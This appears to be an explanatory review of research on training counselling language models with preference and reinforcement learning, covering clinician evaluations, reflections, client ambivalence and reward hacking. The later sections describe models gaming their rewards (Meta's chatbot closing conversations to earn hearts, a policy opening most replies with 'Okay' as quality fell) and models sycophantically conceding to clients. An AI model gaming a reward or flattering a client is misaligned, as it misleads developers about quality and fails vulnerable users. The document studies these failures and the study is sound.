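Each figure is a model's average win rate against the other six, with GPT-5 judging in the role of patients based on the survey. A safety figure of 47.8% therefore means that the model won slightly under half of its comparisons on safety, not that half its replies were dangerous.

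The first two rows are the study's best evidence for learning from comparisons. Both methods used the same top-ranked replies, but DPO also used the bottom-ranked ones. Mistral had written all the replies, so imitating the best mostly trained it to write as it already did. With DPO, it learned what to change from the differences between the best and worst replies.

Multi-objective DPO trains on the empathy pairs but also uses a separate reward model for safety. Training pushes the model harder towards the more empathetic reply if that reply is also safer, and less hard if it is less safe, for example because it comforts someone but overlooks a warning sign. If empathy and safety are weighted equally and the two replies' safety scores differ by 1 point, the pair's influence at the start of training is 0.73 when the more empathetic reply is safer and 0.27 when it is less safe, compared with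 0.50 if safety is ignored.

Compared with training on empathy alone, this lowered empathy by 16 points and raised safety by about 15. That looks worthwhile for a counsellor, because a dangerous reply can do more harm than a slightly cold one. The safety benefit shrank when the researchers added more criteria. The model trained on empathy and safety beat the original Mistral on safety in 69.8% of comparisons and lost in 29.7%. A later model, trained on all six of the study's criteria, had an average safety win rate of 52.3% against the original's 46.8%, and its advantage was not statistically significant.

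The choice of criteria also mattered. The six-criterion model won 74.1% of its comparisons on overall preference, compared with 56.9% for a model trained on general rules of good communication, such as being clear and relevant, and 1.1% for the original model.

### What clinicians preferred, and why their kappas were low

Like Zhang and colleagues, Beikzadeh and colleagues used one language model both to label the training data and to judge the result. They also ran a blinded test in which six licensed clinicians read 100 posts from people seeking help, each with one reply from the six-criterion model and one from the original Mistral. For each criterion, the clinicians could pick either reply or call a tie.

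The clinicians preferred the trained model on all seven questions, including safety and overall preference. On overall preference, the published figures imply that the majority favoured the trained model for 64 posts and the original for 27, with nine ties. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. But GPT-5's simulated patients had favoured the trained model on nearly every post. Part of that difference comes from counting majorities, since a slight preference among 50 simulated patients can produce a majority every time. Still, anyone relying on the simulated patients alone would have expected a much more one-sided result from the clinicians.

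Agreement among the clinicians was very low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.048 on overall preference and 0.184 on safety. This is compatible with their clear preference for the trained model, because kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance on the same items, not how often they chose each model overall.

If six clinicians each prefer the trained model's reply 70% of the time, independently of one another and of the post, any two of them make the same choice 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). This is the agreement expected by chance given how often each chooses the trained model, so kappa is 0. Yet a majority would favour the trained model on 74% of posts and the original on 7%, with ties on the rest. Kappa is low because the clinicians don't agree on which posts the trained model handles better, but they can still agree that it is usually better.

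The low kappas therefore don't undermine the finding that clinicians prefer the trained model on average. That finding and the gains in the other experiments make it fairly safe to conclude that preference training shifts single replies towards what the judges favour. None of these comparisons measured whether clients would do better.

Low agreement matters more if developers want to use the clinicians' choices as training data, because a reward model would need many choices to learn much beyond the general preference for the trained model. The reward model might also learn the wrong reason for that preference, such as length or a warmer tone. Developers can separate these explanations by counting particular skills in the replies, but not from overall preferences alone.

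## Training reflections and open questions

Coders can count reflections and open questions, so it should be easier to check whether training has improved these skills than whether it has produced a better counsellor overall. But a sentence can have the form of a reflection or an open question without functioning as one.

### Form without skill

Here are three more replies to the client who drinks to sleep.

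| Name | Reply |
|---|---|
| The echo | "You know you should drink less, but it's the only thing that gets you to sleep." |
| The invention | "Drinking gets you to sleep, and you're scared of ending up like your father." |
| The disguised tip | "What difference would it make if you put your phone away an hour before bed?" |

The echo is a simple reflection, which is useful to a client. *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (2025) warns that cutting back too far on simple reflections can make MI less effective. But a model can produce an echo just by changing "I" to "you", so an echo is poor evidence that the model has understood the client.

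The invention is harder to judge, because complex reflections are guesses too. The earlier reflection's guess that the client dislikes depending on alcohol had some basis in "I know I should drink less", but nothing in the message suggests a father. A scorer that mainly rewards added meaning could give both replies equally high scores.

The tip disguised as a question is grammatically open, but the counsellor has already picked the answer. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) instructs its classifier to label something a question only if no other MITI code fits better, so the classifier might label this tip as persuasion. A program that checks for "what" at the start and a question mark at the end would count it as an open question.

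### Rewarding reflections with adjustable weights

Min and colleagues ran an early full experiment on training reflections with reinforcement learning. They first trained T5-base, a model with only 220 million parameters, to imitate replies from two counselling datasets, then rewarded it for reflection, fluency and coherence. The reflection reward came from PAIR, their scorer for complex and simple reflections. The fluency reward was higher when another language model assigned the wording a higher probability. The coherence reward came from a classifier that predicted whether the reply belonged to this client's message or to a random one.

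As in GRPO, training compared each reply with the rest of its group, here 10 replies to the same message. What was new was the way Min and colleagues combined the rewards. They used a bandit algorithm, named after a gambler who has to find out which slot machines pay best while playing them. It works like this:

1. The three rewards start with equal weights.
2. The bandit picks one of four actions: raise the weight on reflection, on fluency or on coherence, or leave the weights alone. It favours actions that have worked well so far but sometimes tries the others.
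3. The algorithm increases the chosen weight and rescales all three so that they add up to 1. Picking reflection might raise its weight from 33% to 40% and lower the others to 30% each.
4. The policy trains on the weighted total for a number of steps.
5. The policy writes replies to a separate set of messages. The bandit's own reward is the improvement in the three scores, counted equally, since the last check. That makes the action more or less likely next time, and the cycle restarts at step 2.

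Over five runs, this raised the automated reflection score by 7.8% compared with imitation alone. Equal, fixed weights raised it by 4.5%, and training on one reward at a time lowered it by 3% to 5%. Two MI experts then rated 100 reflections sampled from four of the trained models. The table gives their ratings of reflection quality, rescaled to 0–100, next to the automated scores from the same training run.

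| How training combined the rewards | Automated score | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, chosen by a bandit | 64.2 | 25.3 |
| Equal, fixed weights | 69.4 | 28.3 |
| Weights adjusted by a bandit | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| The same, with current weights and scores as input to the bandit | 74.1 | 29.9 |

The experts would give a score of 50 to a model that always produced simple reflections, and even the best model scored well below that. The scorer and the experts ranked the methods in nearly the same order, which supports the scorer, but gaps of a few points on 100 reflections could easily be due to chance. The experts didn't rate the model trained only by imitation, so their ratings can't show whether reinforcement learning improved its reflections.

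Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) partly filled this gap in *EMORL*. They trained T5-base with the same bandit method, but replaced the coherence reward with one for empathy. Two raters, whom they describe as mental health experts, judged 640 replies from five models, including the original T5-base. The automated scores in the table are for messages from the PAIR dataset, while the human ratings also cover a second dataset.

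| Measure (0–1) | Original T5-base | After bandit training |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection, automated | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Reflection, human | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Fluency, automated | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Fluency, human | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Training taught the model to reflect, though much less well than the automated score suggests. It also made the writing less natural, even though the automated fluency score rose. When a client described feeling stressed and getting injured, the trained model's reply included "you have an injury that was going to put you out". This resembles a reflection because it addresses the client as "you" and mentions the injury, but it barely makes sense. Dropping the coherence reward may have contributed.

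Kong and colleagues also proposed their own method, which trains a separate model for each reward and then blends the models. It needed 44% less training data, but the raters scored its reflections slightly lower, at 0.53. The blended model's reply to the injured client mentioned an office and a job, which the client hadn't brought up. The model appears to have invented these details, though Kong and colleagues count them as new perspectives.

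### Larger models reflect without this training

Better base models have since made this use of reinforcement learning largely unnecessary. *Generation, Distillation and Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing-Style Reflections* (2024) cites earlier research in which reviewers accepted 89% of the reflections from GPT-3 with only a prompt, compared with 80% of those from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for the task. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Reflect?* (Başar, Sun and colleagues, 2025), 184 lay raters generally scored GPT-4's reflections higher than those of human therapists. In the synthetic conversations of *StoryMI* (2026), complex reflections made up 58% to 99% of all reflections, depending on the model, so every model passed MITI's threshold for good practice.

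In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test on 34 recorded sessions between a psychiatrist and patients seeking help for substance use. At each turn, a model received the real conversation so far and a detailed MI prompt, then wrote what the counsellor should say next. The patient's words stayed as recorded. Two coders applied the MITI code without being told who had written the replies.

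| Measure | Psychiatrist | Three models from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 39% | 96% to 99% |
| Reflections per question | 1.2 | 2.8 to 8.7 |
| Median words per turn | 7 | 27 to 46 |

By these counts, the psychiatrist just misses the "fair" threshold for complex reflections, while the models far exceed "good". Jha and colleagues warn that the gap may be partly a measurement artefact. A counsellor's "yeah" can help more than a complex reflection, but MITI coders do not code it.

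In one exchange, a patient who had been describing his father's drinking said that he never drank or smoked until he graduated, and was more into sports. The psychiatrist said "Okay." Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described this as a conscious choice to take a different direction from his father. That is a reasonable guess, but the patient hadn't said it. The patient's next words were already fixed in this study, so the model could get credit for complex reflections without the risk of a patient rejecting them.

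Models with simpler prompts often have a different problem, which is that they ask more questions than they make reflections. *CAMI* (2025) found this in every counselling system it tested. The harder skill for current models is therefore probably choosing between a reflection, a question and "yeah" based on what is going on with the client.

### Training the reasoning before the reply

In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained the choice of strategy instead of the wording of the reply. Their small model, with 3 billion parameters, reads the conversation and writes a private note on the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotion and trust in the counsellor, then on which MI strategy to use next and why. A larger general model writes the reply with this note in its prompt.

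Counsellors don't normally write down such thoughts, so the team had a language model reconstruct them from 110 high-quality sessions in AnnoMI, a collection of staged MI demonstrations. For each counsellor reply, the model wrote a note of thoughts that could have led to it. The team kept the note if it helped GPT-4o write something closer to the real reply than it wrote unaided. Otherwise the model revised the note, up to five times. This produced 31,444 notes.

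The small model first learned to imitate the notes, then trained with GRPO on the sum of three rewards:

| Reward | How the model earns it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The note has every required part | 0 or 1 |
| Alignment | The five judgements about the client and the choice of strategy match a reference note | 0 to 1 |
| Reasonableness | A general reward model, which learned from human preferences, scores the reasoning | 0 to 1 |

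A complete note that matches on four of the six parts and scores 0.7 for reasonableness earns 1 + 0.67 + 0.7 = 2.37. Choosing the right strategy as well would add only 0.17. In recent work, the alignment reward seems to come closest to rewarding coded MI behaviour directly, but it applies to a planned strategy, and none of the three rewards depends on the reply the client reads.

The team tested the system on simulated clients and used a classifier to code its replies. These are the results with GPT-4o writing the replies:

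| Counsellor | Reflections per question | Open questions, share of all questions | Complex reflections, share of all reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a basic MI prompt | 0.28 | 92% | 19% |
| With notes, after imitation only | 1.11 | 82% | 74% |
| With notes, after reinforcement learning too | 1.17 | 72% | 63% |
| Humans in high-quality sessions | 1.28 | 52% | 51% |

Most of the change came from imitation. Reinforcement learning slightly raised the ratio of reflections to questions and lowered the percentages of open questions and complex reflections. As Yang and colleagues point out, this brought all three figures closer to those of good human counsellors. That seems a better standard than assuming higher is always better, which would count the two lower percentages as a decline. A good counsellor asks a closed question when a fact is missing and doesn't look for hidden meaning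 in every sentence.

The trained system's counts were similar to the humans', but its quality scores were lower. On the four overall MITI marks, GPT-4o gave the system between 3.07 and 3.17, and the humans in high-quality sessions between 3.88 and 4.19. That gap of about 0.9 is large on a five-point scale, though Yang and colleagues call the scores comparable. Reinforcement learning had raised each of the system's marks by less than 0.1.

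Ten people, most with master's degrees in counselling, psychology or related fields, also evaluated the system. They judged 72% to 81% of the statements about the client accurate, depending on the part of the note. In one case they approved of a note that steered away from asking the client "what they will do differently", because the question might have led to self-blame. A program that rewarded open questions would have encouraged this one. In another case they preferred a different model's reasoning because MIThinker's seemed too focused on moving the client towards a plan. The experts never compared the model before and after reinforcement learning, so the evidence for that stage comes only from automated measures.

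### What happens when users supply the reward

Rewarding what users like can suppress questions altogether. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Meta's AI chatbot to earn "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. They had some reason to choose this signal, because among new users, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week.

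Their reward model learned from a million conversations to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, giving the hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" |
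|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't. They also tended to close conversations. When a user said their day was going badly, the original model offered to listen and asked what was on their mind. A reply that the reward model scored higher left out the question and added a list of resources and a reminder that tough times are temporary. Another high-scoring reply answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

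This doesn't necessarily mean that users dislike questions. Han and colleagues found that people often use a heart to end a conversation, and that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model could therefore earn more hearts by making its replies sound like the end of a conversation, whereas a question at the end of a reply invites the user to continue.

Counting every message without a heart as a negative example probably made this worse, since only about 0.1% of messages received one. Suppose a counsellor asks "What worries you about the drinking?" and the client writes three honest paragraphs in reply. The question worked, but unless the client also taps a heart, it counts as a negative example. The reward depends on whether the client reacts to the counsellor's message, so it misses the benefit that appears in the client's next message. A warm reply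 doesn't have this disadvantage, because it offers comfort immediately and asks for nothing back.

Some of the lost follow-up questions may not have mattered, since Han and colleagues count "How can I help you further?" as one, and a counsellor wouldn't need it. But the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the last two are close to counselling. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly on helpfulness. That could prevent needless goodbyes, but it would protect counselling questions only if they raised the helpfulness score, which is based on annotators' judgements of general chat.

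### Is a count a safer target than expert preference?

The best argument for training on counts is that raters can agree on them. The coders in Jha and colleagues' study reached good to excellent agreement on everything except rare codes such as seeking collaboration. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, who scored different material for broader qualities, agreed poorly. Counts also help researchers notice unwanted changes. Because Han and colleagues counted follow-up questions, they could report the fall in them, which the rise in hearts would otherwise have hidden.

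But rewarding a count trains the policy to keep producing more of whatever is counted. A judge model can add to this pressure. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), four language-model evaluators reviewed simulated counselling sessions and each picked one reply per session to improve. In 52 of 72 reviews, the suggested change was a complex reflection. That may have been good advice for those sessions, but it would be a mistake to consistently reward complex reflections in models whose reflections are already 96% complex.

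Counts also leave out much of what makes a session good. Most of the models that Jha and colleagues tested made plenty of reflections but seldom affirmed the patient's strengths, stressed that the choice was the patient's, or invited collaboration. A developer could count these behaviours too, but the count would include insincere affirmations and still wouldn't distinguish a well-founded guess from an invention.

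A count is therefore a safer target than overall preference only if the developer aims for a range instead of a maximum. For example, a reward could penalise sessions with fewer than one reflection per question and give no extra credit for more than two. Within that range, clinicians' preferences would be a better guide than the count to which reflection fits the client, or whether to say "yeah" and wait. None of these experiments compared a policy trained on counts with one trained on clinicians' preferences, so the case for combining counts and preferences rests on how each fails separately.

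## Handling ambivalence

When an ambivalent client argues for carrying on as before, MI counsellors try to roll with resistance, which means accepting what the client has said without arguing while still keeping the change in the conversation. This is hard to teach with preference pairs because each pair penalises one bad reply, and a model that learns not to confront clients may start giving in to them, or the reverse.

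Suppose the client who drinks to sleep now says, "It's only a few glasses of wine, and everyone I know does the same." The table shows three possible answers and the warm reply from earlier.

| Name | Reply | Persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The push | "A few glasses every night is too much, whatever your friends do. You need to cut down." | 2 | 0 |
| The surrender | "Wine works for you, and it's normal among your friends. Maybe there's nothing here you need to change." | 0 | 2 |
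| The roll | "It's normal among your friends, and you've still been thinking you should drink less. What's behind that?" | 3 | 3 |
| The warm reply | "I'm so sorry, that must be really hard..." | 1 | 1 |

These are plausible scores on two scales from 0 to 3 that Chen and colleagues devised. Goal persistence measures whether a reply stays focused on the change. Relational attunement measures whether it responds to the client's position and respects their freedom to choose. A score of 2 or more counts as high. The push is high only on persistence, which makes it a confrontation, and the surrender is high only on attunement, which makes it a capitulation. The warm reply also stops addressing the drinking, and its sympathy is too generic to count as attunement, so it is low on both scales. Chen and colleagues call this collapse.

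### Punishing one failure at a time

Chen and colleagues took their 452 moments of sustain talk from AnnoMI, a set of transcripts of 133 MI demonstrations on YouTube and Vimeo. Ten MI practitioners labelled what the counsellor or client was doing in each utterance. *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023) reports that counsellors in the 110 good demonstrations most often answered sustain talk with a reflection (37% of the time). In the 23 poor demonstrations, counsellors answered it with information, advice or similar input 54% of the time.

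A language model scored 4,909 candidate replies to the 452 moments for persistence and attunement. Chen and colleagues then built sets of DPO pairs with the same preferred replies but different rejected ones, which were confrontations, capitulations or a mixture. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on 142 moments from topics absent from the training data. Models from three separate families wrote the scripted replies, labelled the training data and judged the results, so none evaluated its own output.

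For each moment, the judge compared the model's replies from before and after the change, without being told which was which. It chose the reply that better maintained the session's goal and, separately, the one that better respected the client's autonomy. Ties count as half a win, and a win rate of 50% means no change.

| Change to the model | Model | Persistence win rate | Attunement win rate |
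|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against confrontation | Qwen3-8B | 40% | 61% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 51% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 55% |
| DPO against capitulation | Qwen3-8B | 52% | 53% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 46% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 51% |
| DPO against both equally | Qwen3-8B | 42% | 58% |
| Imitating the good replies | Qwen3-8B | 35% | 52% |
| One added sentence of instruction | Qwen3-8B | 45% | 81% |

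Training against confrontation lowered persistence in all nine runs, three for each model. It raised attunement on Qwen3 and Llama but not on Qwen2.5. Training against capitulation had little effect.

One exchange shows how the drawback arises. A client said they drank five or six beers over a whole evening, not all at once. Before training, Qwen3 replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. After training, it called the client's remark a good point and agreed that how someone drinks matters more than the total. The trained model had stopped pressing the client, but only by also dropping the concern about binge drinking.

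A lower β, which lets the model move further from its starting point, increased the trade-off between persistence and attunement. With β at 0.05 instead of 0.5, Qwen3's persistence win rate fell to 26% and its attunement win rate rose to 73%.

The win rates show the direction of the change better than its size. When the judge scored Qwen3's replies one at a time, average persistence stayed at 2.92 out of 3 after training against confrontation, and the share of replies that rolled with resistance went from 85% to 86%. The judge could tell the replies apart side by side, but it rated most of them as good both before and after training.

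### One sentence of instruction

The best result for attunement, a rise to 81%, involved no training. Chen and colleagues added a sentence to Qwen3's prompt telling it to reflect the client's position and respect their autonomy without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. On persistence, the prompted model won 62 of the comparisons and lost 77, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20).

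The evidence is too weak to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the loss of persistence comes from the preference training. They reason that a model can evidently become more attuned without losing persistence, but the instruction's 45% isn't clearly different from the 40% for training against confrontation. The training result also rests on three times as many comparisons. With that many comparisons and the same proportions of wins and losses, the instructed model's loss of persistence would have been statistically significant too (p ≈ 0.03). The instruction also asked for both qualities, whereas the training pairs penalised only one failure.

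Still, the instruction clearly worked better than preference training, improving attunement much more with no greater downside. Chen and colleagues reply that preference training is what shapes deployed models. That matters to a company training a general model, but someone building a counsellor can write a better prompt. Current models also follow instructions better than these three do, so the advantage of prompting has probably grown.

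### What counts as persistence

The persistence score is the weakest part of the experiment. Three coders with two years of counselling training each scored 96 replies, and their average weighted kappa was 0.42 for attunement but only 0.13 for persistence. Two of them agreed fairly well on persistence (0.65), while the third gave higher marks to pushy replies. Chen and colleagues think the third coder confused persistence with pushiness.

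Their scale encourages this because a lecture can earn full marks for persistence. In the MITI manual by Moyers and colleagues, by contrast, a counsellor who supplies the reasons for change instead of drawing them from the client is given as an example of someone who earns the lowest mark for cultivating change talk. Persistence may therefore have fallen partly because the model pushes clients less, which an MI trainer would welcome. After training against confrontation, the share of Qwen3's replies containing phrases such as "you should" or "have you considered" fell from 31% to 22%. In AnnoMI, human counsellors' replies to sustain talk also averaged less persistence in good demonstrations (1.66) than in poor ones (1.95), and both averages are far below Qwen3's. The reply about the beers did lose something useful, but nobody has counted how many other replies did.

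The low kappa doesn't undo the main result, which is based on comparisons. The coders' majority agreed with the judge on 76% of the persistence comparisons that had a winner. Random errors by the judge would pull the win rates towards 50%, so they can't explain a fall in all nine runs. A consistent tendency to mistake pushing for persistence could explain it. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the model that labelled the training data, but that wouldn't rule out this explanation if the judges share the tendency.

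Experts can agree about replies to resistance when the rating scale is clearer. In *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had licensed counsellors with over 10 years' practice rate 3,836 real replies on four qualities. The counsellors first trained with a detailed manual, and their agreement (kappa) was between 0.74 and 0.77. One quality, conversational orientation, resembles persistence, but replies that persuade or debate get the lowest rating and those that open a shared path for exploration get the highest. A reply that pushes the client would rightly score badly on this scale.

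GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, matched the counsellors' three-level rating of this quality only about 45% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the counsellors' ratings and explanations matched it 78% of the time. *FIGS* (2026), a test for excessive agreement with users, also scores agreement and empathy separately. Its human raters reached weighted kappas of about 0.60 on both, so a kappa of 0.13 probably reflects this particular scale more than the difficulty of separating the two failures.

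### From a rejected reply to a skill

The hope behind training on rejected replies is that a model will learn what the experts know. That inference needs five premises:

1. Experts rejected the reply.
2. The chosen reply avoids the fault and is otherwise at least as good.
3. The model would have made the same mistake itself.
4. When the model stops making that mistake, it gives a skilled reply instead of making another one.
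5. A model that gives better single replies has the skill.

In this experiment, a language model rather than experts decided which replies were bad, so the experiment tests a machine's application of MI principles. Even the practitioners' labels in AnnoMI are less reliable than "expert-annotated" suggests. Only one of the ten practitioners labelled each of 126 of the 133 transcripts. On the seven that all ten labelled, their kappa for change talk, sustain talk and neutral talk was 0.47. The division into good and poor sessions came mainly from the videos' titles and descriptions. Clinicians ranking the four replies to the wine drinker would presumably put rolling with resistance above both pushing and surrendering, so a single ranking would penalise both failures.

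It is also doubtful that the chosen replies were as good in other respects. In one published pair, the rejected reply tells the client to set a date to quit drinking. The chosen reply says that feeling overwhelmed makes sense and asks what feels most important right now. The judge gave both full marks for persistence, but only the rejected reply mentions drinking. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to stop mentioning the client's problem.

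Two other results suggest that the chosen replies partly caused the loss of persistence. Training Qwen3 to imitate them, without any rejected replies, lowered its persistence to 35%, further than any DPO run at the same β. On Llama, training against capitulation slightly lowered persistence (17 wins, 36 losses and 89 ties), when it should have raised it. The model that wrote the synthetic good replies was told to include at most one gentle question or double-sided reflection and not to force it into every response, which may have made the replies too mild. The rejected replies must also matter, since Qwen3 lost no persistence when it trained on similar good replies paired with capitulations.

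A developer could test this by making the two replies in each pair nearly identical. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) did so for models that talk with autistic children, where the usual failure is to go along with a child's wrong or evasive answer. A language model changed as little as possible in a reply to fix or introduce the fault, and training then concentrated on the words that differed. For the wine drinker, the rejected reply in a similar pair might be "You've been thinking you should drink less, so you need to stop" and the chosen one "You've been thinking you should drink less. What's behind that?" Both replies mention the drinking, so training on them is less likely to teach the model to avoid the subject.

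The premise that the model itself makes the mistake does not hold for capitulation. Qwen3 capitulated in only about 150 of 1,808 sampled replies, so scripted capitulations probably filled most of its 499 capitulation pairs. DPO can lower its loss on such pairs without changing anything a client would see. For example, if a scripted capitulation has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, cutting that to one in 100 million lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.10 at a β of 0.5.

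Chen and colleagues report that this happened in their first runs, which used only scripted bad replies. The model learned to tell good replies from bad in about 80% of training pairs, but its own replies didn't measurably change until the team added the model's own failures to the data. The explanation is plausible, but the first runs also used one pass over the data instead of three, and half the learning rate. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues attribute the same null result to too small an update. They would need to repeat the scripted runs with the later settings to separate the two causes.

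The evidence that punishing capitulation does nothing is even weaker for the other two models, because Qwen2.5 had only 20 capitulation pairs, enough for at most six weight updates, and Llama had 47. Lai and colleagues found a large effect in models that often gave in. An autism specialist judged that their three models avoided going along with the child in 30% to 35% of replies at first, 57% to 65% after training to imitate therapists, and 80% to 88% after ordinary DPO. A version of DPO that concentrated on the changed words raised this to between 89% and 93%. The right response is clearer in that therapy than in MI, because the therapist sets the task, but the result shows that preference training can reduce giving in when a model does it often.

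Larger models in longer conversations may also give in more than these three did. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, reports that models wrongly yielded to the user in 7.0% of replies in multi-turn conversations and 2.5% in single exchanges. In *When Clients Stop Following*, Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and other general models counsel simulated clients who resisted. The models fell back on explaining psychology and asking for information instead of addressing the resistance. In MI, explaining things to someone who is pushing back can count as persuasion, so the models weren't simply giving in. Developers should find out how a model fails over several turns before deciding which failure to penalise.

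When Qwen3 stopped confronting clients, it sometimes conceded the point instead of rolling with the resistance, so the fourth premise fails too. Chen and colleagues recommend a training signal against both confrontation and capitulation. Their own attempt, with equal shares of each, gave 42% for persistence and 58% for attunement, on the same trade-off curve as the other mixtures. If the capitulation half was mostly scripted, it may have done little except dilute the confrontation half, and the recommendation remains untested. One way to test it would be to collect the model's own concessions after it has been trained against confrontation, when there should be more of them, and use those as the rejected replies in a second round.

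Even a model that passed this test would only have shown that it can answer one message well. The clinicians interviewed for *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) thought that agreeing with a client can help, as long as challenge and movement follow. Conceding the point about the wine might be a mistake if the counsellor stops there, or a good way to prepare the client for a harder question two turns later. The pairs contain no later turns, so training on them can't teach a model to distinguish these two cases.

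## Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when training raises a policy's reward-model score but doesn't improve, or even worsens, what the developers wanted the score to measure. For a counselling model, that is usually how highly a clinician would rate its replies. Developers can detect hacking only with a second measure of quality that isn't used in training, because the score rises whether the replies are getting better or worse.

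### Inaccuracy, sycophancy and trade-offs

Reward hacking occurs when training leads the policy to exploit an error in the reward model. If the reward model scores replies that open with "Okay" too highly, for example, the error does no harm until the policy learns to open replies that way.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when that conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. A counsellor who agrees that nightly wine is harmless is being sycophantic, whatever the cause. This is also reward hacking if a policy learned to agree because the reward model overrated agreement. If the clinicians who labelled the data preferred agreement themselves, the reward model predicted their preferences correctly, and whether this counts as hacking depends on whether the developers wanted to measure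 those preferences or good counselling. Opening most replies with "Okay" can be reward hacking without being sycophantic.

In a trade-off, the policy improves on what the score measures but gets worse at something else. The models that became more attuned to clients but less persistent about change show a trade-off, because a separate judge detected the gain in attunement. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, was reward hacking when it got more "love" reactions by saying goodbye.

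### Why hacking grows with training

Training favours replies with high scores, and a reply can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Stronger optimisation for the score makes overrated replies more common.

An invented example shows how optimising for a reward model's score can eventually lower quality. Suppose a reply's score is its true quality plus an error, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One reply in 1,000 contains a trick that gives it a score of 8, although its quality is −2. A simple way to optimise is to generate several replies and keep the highest-scoring one.

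| Replies generated | Average score of the reply kept | Average quality | Chance that it contains the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2% |
| 64 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | −0.4 | 63% |

A small set of candidate replies rarely includes one that uses a trick to raise its score without being better, so a higher score mostly means a better reply. Among 1,000 candidates, the highest-scoring reply usually uses such a trick. Training a policy has a similar effect, but it also makes a successful trick more common in the policy's later replies.

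The usual training objective includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. Shapira and colleagues show that a habit spreads under this objective exactly when the starting model's replies that show the habit have a higher average e^(reward/β) than its other replies. When β is small, a few very high scores can dominate that average. Suppose 1% of replies opening with "Okay" score 3 and the rest score −0.1, while all other replies score 0. Opening with "Okay" then lowers the average score. At a β of 5 it becomes slightly less common, but at a β of 0.5 its odds rise almost fivefold.

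*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the gain in true quality can never exceed

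σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is how much the quality of replies varies, K is the allowed KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible replies that would suit a given message. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't help and risks reward hacking. Doubling the comparisons raises this limit by at most 0.7, because the limit is logarithmic. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted curve on up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, and the curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

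The usual penalty on K therefore helps, though Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) warn in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that it can also limit genuine improvement. Training without a reward model doesn't reliably avoid the problem, since the win rate of the counsellor trained with DPO on PsyCoPref's fixed pairs also rose and then fell.

### The Sword Health experiment

Baldo and colleagues at Sword Health followed a counselling model through this whole process. They started with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that had already been further trained for clinical appropriateness. At each of 200 steps, the policy wrote 16 replies to each of 32 real, anonymised conversations. The only reward came from their Bradley-Terry model of psychologists' preferences. They trained the policy with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

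Their outside measure was MindEval, a test that Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) developed with clinical psychologists. A language model plays a patient with a detailed life history and talks to the counselling model. A judge model then reads the whole conversation and gives separate marks from 1 to 6 for clinical accuracy, ethical conduct, understanding the patient, the therapeutic relationship, and communication problems typical of AI, such as wordiness and stock phrases. The final score is the average over 50 patients. None of the 12 general models in the original study reached 4.

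The reward-model score rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. About half of the decline came from the mark for AI-typical communication, which fell from 3.29 to an average of 2.52 late in training. The other four marks also fell, by 0.12 to 0.25, so the decline wasn't limited to style.

Baldo and colleagues then tested the final policy on 1,000 new conversations. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" had grown from almost none to about 60%. Replies had also become longer and more likely to contain:

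- several questions at once
- three or more sentences restating what the client had said
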